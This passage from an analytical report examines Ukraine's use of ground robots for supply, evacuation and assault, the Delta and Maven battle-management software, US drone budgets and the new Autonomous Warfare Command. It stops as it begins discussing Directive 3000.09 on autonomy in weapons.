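Ukraine has ordered robots on a similar scale. Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute, says industry delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. Between January and the middle of 2026, the ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000, which it called nearly double the 2025 total. This implies that it contracted for somewhat more than 11,000 robots in 2025, fewer than the 15,000 delivered. Purchases by units and charities could account for the difference. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* says the 2025 deliveries were more than twice the procurement target, which would put the target below 7,500.

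### How much of the work is supply

Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. In a briefing reported by Small Wars Journal (2025), a Ukrainian official put the share for supply and evacuation at 47 percent. The official was describing Ukrainian robots in general and spoke at least several months earlier. Other units may have used a larger share of their robots for engineering work and one-way attacks than the brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots and uses it mainly for transport.

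Robots carry 80 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's supplies, according to Rivero, and up to 90 percent of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment's, according to Bidochko. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives roughly 80 percent for all front-line logistics, but it is probably generalizing from one unusually well-equipped brigade to the entire army.

Ground robots delivered 30 tons of cargo for the 3rd Assault Brigade in January 2025 and 300 tons in the same month a year later. Kyiv Post reports that they carry at most 370 tons a month across the brigade, but only ten tons in a typical week to forward positions. If both of its figures are right, robots move most of the cargo over less exposed ground and take a much smaller part to the trenches.

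The effect on casualties is less certain than these figures. Rivero writes that, according to the General Staff, robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent. Bidochko traces the number to a 2024 General Staff model that forecast what systematic use of robots could achieve, and nobody had measured such a reduction.

### Bringing back the wounded

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk judged the route to a casualty too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. They sent a Bizon ground robot, which drove about 12 kilometres each way. An FPV drone hit the robot, and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but it brought the soldier back alive in a mission that took 12 hours.

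The Bizon averaged two kilometres per hour, slower than a person walks. Ukrainian robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, and at that speed the 24 kilometres would have taken a little over an hour and a half. The robot must have spent most of the mission moving very slowly or standing still. On a long mission, the enemy has more time to find the robot, and the control link is more likely to fail.

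A better-known rescue succeeded with the seventh robot, after six had been lost. The soldier had a shattered foot and had been stranded for 33 days, while aerial drones brought him food and water. Four of the lost robots belonged to neighbouring units, according to a statement by the 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. The seventh robot, a Maul, travelled 64 kilometres in just under six hours, including 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel.

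The Maul carries its passenger in an armoured capsule. *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, says that a mine blew off one of the robot's wheels on the way out and that Russian drones hit it on the way back. The capsule protected the soldier, though surgeons later had to amputate the injured limb.

Rivero places this soldier 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, but that was the length of the whole route, there and back. Half of that is 32 kilometres, close to the 30 or so that *Soldier* gives. The distance inside Russian-held territory may be shorter still, because the robot had to start from the Ukrainian side. The details come from the medical battalion, which also helped design the Maul.

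One of the battalion's trips with the capsule failed when a Russian drone hit the moving robot with a wounded soldier inside. A neighbouring unit collected him with no further injuries. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (2026) reports this strike but mainly describes another rescue, which took even more attempts than the Maul's.

Such cases are probably much harder than the average evacuation, and units have more reason to publicise rescues that eventually succeed than ones they abandon. They do show how much commanders are willing to spend on a rescue. At the Maul's price of about £15,000, six robots would cost about £90,000, while several rescue teams could have died in six failed attempts on foot. The soldier still had to wait more than a month.

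### The cost of a delivery

A supply robot costs roughly as much as a small car. UNITED24, Ukraine's state fundraising platform, reports raising about 2.93 million hryvnias and buying five TerMIT robots, each able to carry up to 398 kilograms (*TerMIT Robots, Fundraised Together With Glovo, Are Heading to the Frontlines*, 2025). That is about 585,000 hryvnias per robot, or $14,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Small Wars Journal puts the price of ground robots at $10,000 to $30,000.

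The cost of lost robots per completed delivery is:

Price of one robot × robots lost ÷ deliveries completed

Loss rates vary much more than prices. A commander in the 92nd Brigade told Small Wars Journal of losing two robots in 60 missions. Robot Today reports that a robot lasts seven or eight trips, though the source of this figure is hard to trace. The Lowy Institute reports the worst rate, four failures in five trips under some conditions. The table assumes a price of $15,000 and a load of 250 kilograms.

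| Loss rate | Robots lost per delivery | Cost per delivery | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots in 60 missions | 0.03 | $500 | $2 |
| One robot in 7.5 trips | 0.13 | $2,000 | $8 |
| Four trips in five fail, and each failure destroys the robot | 4 | $60,000 | $240 |

The figures in the first two rows are slightly too low because they are based on every trip delivering its load. The last row is a worst case, because a unit may be able to recover a robot that gets stuck.

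In late 2025, the head of the robot manufacturer Tencore said one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day, a figure Bidochko cites. Over 30 days, that is 60 to 150 robots, worth $0.9 million to $2.25 million at the same price. If this brigade moved 300 tons a month, as the 3rd Assault Brigade did, it lost $3 to $7.50 worth of robots per kilogram delivered. This falls between the first two rows, so an ordinary delivery probably costs several hundred to about two thousand dollars.

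These figures exclude the cost of the operators, the repair workshop, the satellite service and any cargo destroyed with the robot. A few dollars per kilogram is very expensive for drinking water, but Ukrainian commanders pay it because they would otherwise have to send a dozen soldiers through the same area on foot. At $60,000 a trip, a commander might still send robots for a wounded soldier, but would probably look for another way to deliver water.

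### Robots in the attack

Assaults are a tiny part of the robots' work. UNITED24 Media reports dozens of them, compared with more than 100,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first eight months of 2026.

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. According to the brigade's statement in Defense One (2026), another robot was approaching an already destroyed dugout when the survivors gave up to avoid being blown up. Aerial drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade said it used no infantry and had no losses.

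The brigade is the only source for this sequence of events. Even by its account, the robots succeeded because the defenders decided to surrender. If they had stayed in the ruins or hidden nearby, someone might have had to go in and search for them.

Units tried several other methods in 2026, and the evidence for these also comes mostly from the units themselves:

- In May, the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots. One distracted the defenders while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.
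- In July, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The 123rd Brigade, which carried out the mission, said that the robot engaged targets there.
- In September, during an offensive near Lyman called Vivaldi, the 3rd Army Corps used robots that each carried two grenade launchers. Mukhina (2026), in *New Vivaldi tactic*, reports that they fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the shelters.
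- In the same offensive, heavy drones set attack robots down more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*.

The largest reported robot assault took place near Lyman and became public on 6 November. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites Russian Telegram channels that counted 28 robots. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

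The Russian channels said that their side repelled the attack. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that Russian sources credited FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won. The Russian channels had an interest in reporting a victory, but 24 Канал, a Ukrainian broadcaster, and Axe, an American journalist writing for another Ukrainian outlet, both accept that the attack failed.

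24 Канал argues that the assault was still a success as a precedent, because no Ukrainian infantry died. This is a low standard, since any attack without infantry would meet it, even one that takes no ground. The robots might have achieved more if they had drawn Russian drones away from a simultaneous attack elsewhere, but neither outlet describes such an attack.

RAND had urged caution in April, after Ukraine announced that robots had captured a Russian position. It expects ground robots to have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. A supply robot only needs to reach a known place, while an attacking robot must also find hidden defenders and respond to what they do. The failure near Lyman fits this view, though one battle isn't enough to confirm it. The Lowy Institute similarly writes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to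 hold ground.

Armed robots are better suited to defence than to attack. In the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun held a position at an intersection for 45 days. It didn't have to cross open ground under fire each time it fought, and its operator could wait for the attackers to appear. The 3rd Army Corps reported the operation and claimed that it was fully robotic.

### Links and eyes

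Supply routes are now longer than the control range of many early ground robots. Bidochko writes that many early models had a range of two to five kilometres, while the routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more through the area under drone surveillance.

Crews therefore combine radio, satellite and fibre-optic links, and some now work far from the front. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes an operator who steered a robot from dozens of kilometres away as it carried nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition. A crew member told Asia Times that one robot in the 92nd Brigade has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best one, but that heavy jamming can still cut the link completely.

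Satellite control has become less dependable since mid-2026, when Russia began using jammers that flood the frequencies of Starlink terminals. The jammers are mainly a defence against drones flying far behind the front, but they also cut the link to ground robots that use Starlink. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* calls connectivity the biggest constraint on ground robots and warns against relying on one provider.

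A second problem is that a robot's camera sits close to the ground. The operator may not see a crater until the robot reaches it, and can't see a soldier behind the next wall. Many crews solve this by flying a small drone overhead. At the intersection, a drone watched continuously, detected Russian movement and sent targeting data to the robot's operator, who could then aim where the attackers were about to appear.

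The drone gives the robot's operator a better view but adds a crew and another link that can fail. "One robot" is also a misleading description of the defence of the intersection, which needed at least a robot operator and a continuous rotation of drones. Darkness protects robots without extra equipment, and units avoid driving them by day because FPV crews spot them so easily.

### Twenty kilometres with little steering

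If a robot can drive itself, its operator needs the link less often. In October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard tested this on a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) gives the unit's account, in which the drive worked as follows:

1. Before the mission, a scanning system travelled along the route and measured the terrain with lidar, which uses laser pulses to find distances.
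2. Software turned the measurements into a three-dimensional model.
3. During the drive, the robot's cameras recognised the road, its edges and any obstacles, and its software decided how to steer.
4. The operator could adjust the route, set speeds for different sections and take over when necessary.

The robot drove 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route by itself, and the operator steered for the other 1.4 kilometres. At the end of November, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported a drive of almost 20 kilometres by the same method. This may have been a second drive or the October one reported again.

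This is a large advance on 2025, when Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous ground navigation. The commander of the regiment's robot battalion said the operator becomes a dispatcher instead of a driver, and one person should eventually supervise several robots.

If steering took up 7 percent of the time as well as the distance, the fan-out formula would allow one operator to run 14 robots. The real number would be much lower, because the operator probably took over at the most difficult places, where the robot moves slowly, and still has to watch for mines and drones during the rest of the trip. Mukhina says the benefit is that the crew is free to watch for these threats, which is useful even with a single robot.

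The method suits supply runs because robots use the same routes repeatedly, but it requires a scan of each route first, and a new crater or fallen tree can make the model out of date. Regular use of one route also helps the enemy choose where to lay mines. The robot still needs a link to an operator for situations its software can't handle, and if a jammer blocks the link there, the robot is stuck.

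Evacuation is the next planned use, and it will be a harder test because crews cannot always scan the route to a wounded soldier beforehand. Ukraine has set a stricter limit for weapons. According to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center, it wants most processes to be automatic but a person to make the final decision to move, fire or detonate. In the October drive, a person decided where the robot would go and the software did most of the steering, so "move" can only refer to the overall order.

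### Buying with points

Ukrainian units choose many of their own robots. After Brave1 verifies a mission in Delta, the unit can spend its ePoints in an online shop, Brave1 Market. The defence ministry's procurement agency has contracts with the manufacturers, which supply the unit through the DOT-Chain Defence system.

A unit earns 70 to 120 points for evacuating one wounded person, depending on difficulty, according to dev.ua. Brave1's director told Janes that a unit gets 12 points for causing an enemy casualty and 40 for destroying a tank. If these values applied at the same time, one rescue earned about as much as six to ten enemy casualties. Units also get points for replacing an ordinary supply run with an uncrewed one.

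By mid-2026, units had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots through the programme that year. That would buy about 3,200 TerMITs, equal to roughly 15 percent of the 22,000 robots under contract. Most orders therefore probably still come from central purchasing, but the units' choices show the ministry and manufacturers which models soldiers want.

This influences design because a manufacturer can lose customers quickly if its robot breaks down or is hard to control. Soldiers also help design the robots. The medical battalion developed the Maul with the company DevDroid, and specialists from the Lava regiment helped set the requirements for the self-driving software. Rivero describes workshops in unmanned systems battalions, each with 10 to 12 people who modify robots when they arrive and change their frequencies in response to Russian jamming. In Future Combat Systems,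 by contrast, the Army set the requirements years before any soldier used the machines.

The points system gives units a reason to prefer missions that are easy to complete and verify, and a unit with many robots can earn the points to buy more. Odessa Journal lists the 3rd Assault Brigade, the 1st Separate Medical Battalion and the 92nd Brigade's unmanned systems company among the leading earners. Much of the public evidence about ground robots comes from these units, so an ordinary brigade probably gets worse results than that evidence suggests.

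### What NATO armies have copied

NATO armies have so far taken up Ukrainian methods mainly in studies and exercises. NATO's joint analysis and training centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, has begun studying ground robots. In June 2025 the US Army's training command assessed an all-robot assault by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade in late 2024. The command recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robots to breach obstacles. Shephard Media's *NATO’s Crystal Arrow factors in Ukrainian UGV lessons as European interest grows* reports that a NATO exercise has also drawn on Ukraine's experience.

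*Soldier* gave its readers the Maul's price, speed and range, a sign of British interest in the robot. The US Army has gone further by letting its units order UNEX, the Ukrainian-designed robot it tried in Germany. TechRadar's *Addressing one of the most dangerous missions in ground combat* explains that such a robot is appealing for evacuation because medics no longer have to cross the most exposed ground.

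Ukraine's repair system may be harder to copy than its robots. Ukrainian workshops fix many robots within hours. Rivero recalls that American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan often sent broken robots back to Massachusetts. The military also had repair shops in both wars. Rivero cites a repair vehicle developed by the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union as an example for NATO forces. It costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment.

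Bidochko thinks the smaller countries on NATO's eastern border should adopt robotic supply promptly, because they have few soldiers to lose and would be fighting on their own territory. An army fighting overseas would have to transport spare parts, technicians and communications equipment along with the robots. It might also have to start without a map of the routes. The Lava regiment needed a separate scanning trip to make one, even on ground Ukraine controlled.

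## Buying machines or the software that directs them

A Ukrainian unit can use one program, Delta, to plan a robot's supply run, look for targets and report its results. This battle-management software merges reports from many sensors into a shared picture and helps commanders assign units and weapons to tasks. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, which CSIS thinks would be unmanageable without a common system. Ukraine has therefore built the software while buying machines in huge numbers. The United States has also paid for both, but through separate organisations, and its military services still use several competing systems.

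### From one drone's report to a strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian howitzer under some trees. The table shows how the sighting might lead to an attack.

| Step | What Delta does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Streams the video and uses AI to help analyse it | Judge whether the object is a howitzer |
| Report | Shows the sighting on a shared map | Check it against other reports |
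| Identify | Helps distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones | Make sure that the gun isn't Ukrainian |
| Assign | Shows which drones are nearby and carries messages | Decide whether to attack and choose a crew |
| Attack | Helps keep drones out of each other's way | Prepare the charge, fly the drone and aim it |

The map also draws on commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare equipment, allied intelligence and civilian reports sent through a chatbot called eVorog. These sources help because a single video can mislead. A howitzer filmed among trees is less likely to be a decoy if a villager has reported gunfire from those trees.

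In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, Delta automates much of the information gathering and some of the analysis, but leaves the choice of action to people. A commander still decides on the attack, and a pilot still flies each drone. CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions from detection through to the choice of weapon, so it wants the Pentagon to regulate the software as a weapon.

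In Uruzgan in 2010, the Predator crew's mistaken description of a convoy reached the ground commander and the helicopter pilots, and all of them acted on it. A shared map could spread such a mistake to many more people, though the map's other sources might also expose it if somebody takes the time to compare them.

### The volunteers' map

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. As the war required, its developers added applications one at a time, including video streaming, secure messaging and a way to keep drones apart. CSIS stresses that the developers were meeting the needs of front-line units rather than trying to give a general control of the whole force.

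Delta's developers connected new equipment first. Delta was useful when it was only a map, and it already worked with drones and commercial satellites before they linked it to Poland's TOPAZ artillery system and to Link 16, the radio network that NATO aircraft and ships use to exchange data. Future Combat Systems took nearly the opposite approach, and many of its machines were of little use until the network was ready.

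Russia has followed a similar path. Its drone units use Glaz/Groza ("Eye" and "Thunderstorm"), a set of programs that civilian developers built to meet demand from the front. The Russian military is also building Svod, its equivalent of Delta, and has largely shelved a much more ambitious command system after 20 years of work. According to CSIS, Russian military theorists have repeatedly named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage. This is better evidence of Delta's value than Ukraine's own praise because the theorists had no reason to flatter it, although they may have wanted to persuade Russia to fund a rival system.

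### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up the best-known American equivalent, Project Maven, in 2017 for the narrower purpose of labeling drone imagery that its analysts had no time to watch. In this kind of work, people first mark the vehicles or buildings in many images. Software learns from these examples to mark similar objects in new footage, so analysts can go straight to the parts that may matter.

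Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir, grew out of that project and combines many streams of data on a digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the original kind of image recognition is now only one of those streams. Staff use the system for intelligence and targeting, and increasingly for command.

By March 2026 every American combatant command was using Maven. These commands each direct forces from all the services in one region or for one function. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the system was in wide use in operations against Iran and had integrated Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Two doublings would give 80,000 by May 2026, but nobody outside the company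 seems to have counted the users. The figure doesn't show how often people use the system or whether it improves their decisions.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. Feinberg wrote that this would give Maven stable funding, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army was to manage all the contracts. The change was also meant to bring stricter testing and clarify who was responsible for the system's performance.

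Maven became a permanent programme while American forces were still using it in a war. The Army paid for the TALON robot entirely from war funding, so TALON never had the security of a permanent programme.

Permanent adoption ties the Pentagon to one supplier. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*, a Reuters story, says the decision locks in the military's long-term use of Palantir's targeting technology. CSIS argues that the government should own software this important, so that it doesn't depend on a chief executive's decisions. Project Maven had already run into this problem in 2018, when Google, one of its first contractors, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested.

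### Joining every sensor to every weapon

Feinberg's order was part of a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes the plan's goal as a "network of networks" that securely links the sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers of all the services. An Army drone could then find a target for a Navy missile that is closer than any Army weapon.

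This is hard to turn into something an engineer can build. CSIS complains that the Pentagon calls CJADC2 "a concept, architecture, and approach" and has no single clear definition of it. Meanwhile the services have gone ahead with their own versions:

- The Navy has Project Overmatch.
- The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System.
- The Marine Corps has a licence for Maven under its Project Dynamis.
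- The Army has a contract for Maven but in July 2025 also launched Next Generation Command and Control, with teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril building prototypes.

Drone makers sell control software that works only with their own products. The JAUS message standard was meant to solve the same problem for ground robots, but the number of connections needed is now much larger. Linking four command systems to 400 types of drone would take 1,600 separate connections, while a common standard would reduce that to 404 adaptations, one for each system and each type of drone.

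The Army tried a quicker remedy in May 2026. It brought large contractors to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, an event where they worked on getting their systems to exchange data. CSIS calls this a step in the right direction but only a patch. The Pentagon also asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 to move beyond what a DefenseScoop headline calls "fragmented" CJADC2 systems.

Maven may be the wrong tool for the gap that remains. CSIS says Maven's developers built it to show an intelligence picture, which mostly covers where the enemy is. To run thousands of drones, an army also needs an operational picture that shows where its own drones are, which airspace is free and who has which task. Without it, two crews may attack the same truck while another gets away.

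Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has meanwhile replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems and that staff now use it for supply chains and budgets. This may save a headquarters a lot of time, but it does little for a platoon leader with a few drones. Army units told CSIS that they were still struggling with poorly suited versions of the Android map software they use at the front.

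CSIS's comparison is a little unfair to the United States. Ukraine is fighting one war, mostly on its own territory, and could build much of its system from scratch, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States has to connect ships, aircraft and satellites around the world, many of which it bought decades ago and can't simply replace. But these differences don't explain why each service needed its own new system.

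### From Replicator to a $54 billion request

The Pentagon was also trying to buy more robots. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program that aimed to field several thousand machines cheap enough to lose in combat within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. By August 2025 the program had fielded hundreds.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon put DAWG under Special Operations Command because that command can move quickly, work across the services and buy equipment under flexible rules. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that DAWG leads on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance concentrates on small FPV drones.

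SOFX's *SOUTHCOM Launches Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Few organisations could spend such an increase well in one year, and much of it would presumably go through the services and existing programmes.

*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) has the best breakdown of the $53.6 billion in the fiscal 2027 request called Drone Dominance.

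| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defending against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Getting machines to work together ("collaborative autonomy") | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The total is so close to the DAWG figure that the two probably cover mostly the same money, although Oliverio and SOFX attach it to different programmes. On these figures, the Pentagon wanted to spend nearly four times as much on buying unmanned systems as on getting them to work together. The gap may be smaller, since the price of a drone includes its onboard software, and Maven and the rest of CJADC2 have their own budgets. Defences and logistics together make up more than half of the request, so "drones" is a misleading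 label for it.

In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems within the year, and millions later. The closest thing to a firm order is a $1 billion plan, announced in December 2025, to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That works out to roughly $2,900 per drone and about 170,000 drones a year, or 11 percent of the number of FPV drones that Ukrainian companies built in 2024.

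### What Congress has funded

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns* reports that most of the Pentagon's DAWG request depended on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The administration sought $350 billion for defence this way.

According to Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons were that such money is more flexible, that it suits one-time increases, and that the technology DAWG buys is changing quickly. The last reason is sensible, because a drone that works this year may be useless once an enemy learns to jam it. But rapid change also means the military will have to keep buying new drones, which is an argument for regular funding.

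In July the House unveiled a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, $290 billion less than the request (Hadley, 2026, *House Unveils $60B Reconciliation Bill*). Even if all of it went to robots, it would barely cover the DAWG request. In October the bill meant to pay for the start of the new robot command was still in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

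The Senate Appropriations Committee instead put some of the money into its regular spending bill. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. That $3 billion is about 5 percent of the request but 13 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026. It would buy about a million small drones at $2,900 each, but DAWG's larger drones will cost more. The bill is a committee's proposal, so the 2026 amount remains the firm figure for DAWG's funding.

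The Senate Appropriations Committee also explained its objection to one-time money in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It pointed out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funding almost a year after Congress passed it. Temporary spending laws, which keep the government running when Congress is late with its budget, do not extend programmes funded by reconciliation. The committee thought that companies would invest in new factories only if they could expect steady orders.

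The Army's experience with its bomb-disposal robots after the wars supports the committee's case. TALON, one of those robots, lacked regular funding. Maven now has such funding, but the plan for the new drones would repeat TALON's problem on a much larger scale.

If reconciliation fails, the Pentagon could pay for drones by giving up other weapons. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that it would consider cutting expensive conventional systems to protect drone spending. Such cuts would show the Pentagon's priorities more clearly than a request for extra money, but they would probably meet strong opposition in Congress.

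### A command for robots

The organisations responsible for robots have changed as quickly as the budgets. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit inside an existing combatant command. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had just launched its own. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full combatant command for robots under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). That summer the Pentagon placed DAWG under a new manager for all unmanned systems, according to *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* in Inside Unmanned Systems.

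On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would also have a four-star commander. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", so it could presumably do some of the buying and training that the Army, Navy and Air Force normally do for themselves. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who was running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

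A memo of 30 November set the schedule, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes:

- By 4 December 2026, the team would send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, it would consult Congress about the command's powers.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander.
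- By 1 October 2027, the command would reach its first level of operational readiness.

Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if the authorisation did not arrive in time. Delegation might be enough to coordinate existing programmes, but it would leave the command weaker in disputes with the services and easier for a later secretary to dissolve. The annual defence policy bill is an obvious way to pass the authorisation, but the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text only on 8 December, after the first of the memo's deadlines.

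The case for a single command is that buying robots and learning to use them are different tasks. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, one witness cited a specialised Russian drone command that buys equipment, develops tactics and trains operators. The witness thought Russia's advantage came from this organisation as well as from its technology. Hegseth similarly said that the lesson from Ukraine was the importance of being able to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars.

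A central command could also slow adaptation. Ukrainian units choose many of their own robots and modify them in their own workshops, and Delta grew from requests by people at the front. Hegseth has promised to give front-line units more say over decisions and money, which would help, but a new four-star headquarters is an odd way to begin doing that. The strongest argument for the command may be that, with enough authority, it might be able to make all the services use a common software system, which no single service can do.

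### Does software decide the outcome?

CSIS calls software that coordinates drones "the warfighting system" and argues that the side with the better software will win more engagements, faster. It bases this argument largely on an estimate that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions. In a 2026 paper, a US Army officer also calls software the centre of gravity for military robots, meaning the source of strength on which everything else depends. The officer considers integration the main difficulty, which fits the American experience with CJADC2.

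The 80 percent figure is weaker support than it seems. CSIS applies it to both sides but also says that Russia was still rushing to build an equivalent of Delta, so Russia reached about the same share with less mature software. The figure shows that drones matter a great deal, but CSIS doesn't compare units that have similar drones and different software, which would be a better test of the software's value.

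CSIS also presents software as the only way to reduce the three to six people needed for each FPV strike. Ukraine already uses Delta widely and still needs those people. Delta can stop them from sending a drone to the wrong field, but it doesn't fly the drone. Software on the drone, such as terminal guidance, is more likely to reduce the crew or at least help the same crew get more hits. CSIS does distinguish between onboard autonomy and the software that coordinates a whole force, and says that an army needs both. The paper's title, which says that software and not drones will decide the next war, therefore claims more than the paper argues.

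Software such as Delta can help a unit choose a route and record a delivery, but if the unit has no robot, soldiers have to carry the load. Even with better software and more robots, Ukraine still needs infantry to hold ground.

The war with Iran also shows the limits of a good network. American forces had Maven and still lost about a quarter of their Reapers. Better software might have kept some of the aircraft away from air defences, but it couldn't have replaced the ones that were shot down.

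But more machines don't always help either, as the Air Force's backlog of unwatched drone video showed. Suppose a unit has 100 attack drones a day, crews for 40 flights and 25 confirmed targets. More drones wouldn't let it make more attacks, but software that found another 15 targets would raise the number from 25 to 40. After that, the unit would need more crews, or drones that take less of a crew's time. If the enemy then destroyed 80 of the drones, the unit would need more drones most, because it would have only 20 left for 40 crewed flights.

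A general answer to the dispute is therefore unlikely. The United States in 2026 has a fairly strong case for spending more on common software, because its services already own many machines that can't easily share data. It also has a strong case for buying cheap drones, because it makes far fewer of them than Ukraine does. Buying millions of drones before anyone has decided which system will direct them is much harder to justify.

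If software is the centre of gravity, then according to military theory it is also what an enemy should attack. A force that relies on one program to coordinate all its drones could lose much of its effectiveness to a cyberattack or a jammed network, even if every drone survives.

### Network-centric warfare again

Delta gives units a common picture and helps the best-placed crew act on it, which is close to the network-centric warfare that Cebrowski and Garstka described in 1998. It also grew from the bottom up, as Cebrowski thought such systems should.

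Ukraine expects less of its networks than American planners did in the early 2000s. Those planners gave up heavy armour in Future Combat Systems because they assumed that information would protect the crew. Information has since become more valuable, but it has not replaced protection. Ukrainian soldiers have a far better picture of the battlefield than the Army's planners could have provided in 2003, and they still dig in, spread out and avoid moving by day. They also expect links to fail, so they carry spare radios, use fibre-optic cables and buy drones that can finish an attack on their own.

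CJADC2 is closer to the older American approach, because the Pentagon starts with a plan to connect everything and then looks for the software to do it. Making Maven its backbone is an improvement, since people already use Maven, but the plan still depends on secure links among all the services. The drones the Pentagon wants to buy will be a better investment if they can do something useful when those links fail.

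The old worry that generals will use the network to control sergeants also remains. Delta carries live video from the front, and headquarters use its records to award points to units. A commander now has most of the tools needed to direct a single drone crew from far away, although CSIS says that Delta's developers weren't trying to help commanders micromanage.

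## Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over force

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the Pentagon's main rule on which decisions in an attack it may leave to a machine. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control every shot, though news reports have often said it does one or the other.

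The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the directive aimed to reduce the frequency and harm of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The directive is therefore closer to a safety rule than to an arms-control agreement, and much of it concerns testing and approval.

### Who selects the target

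The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

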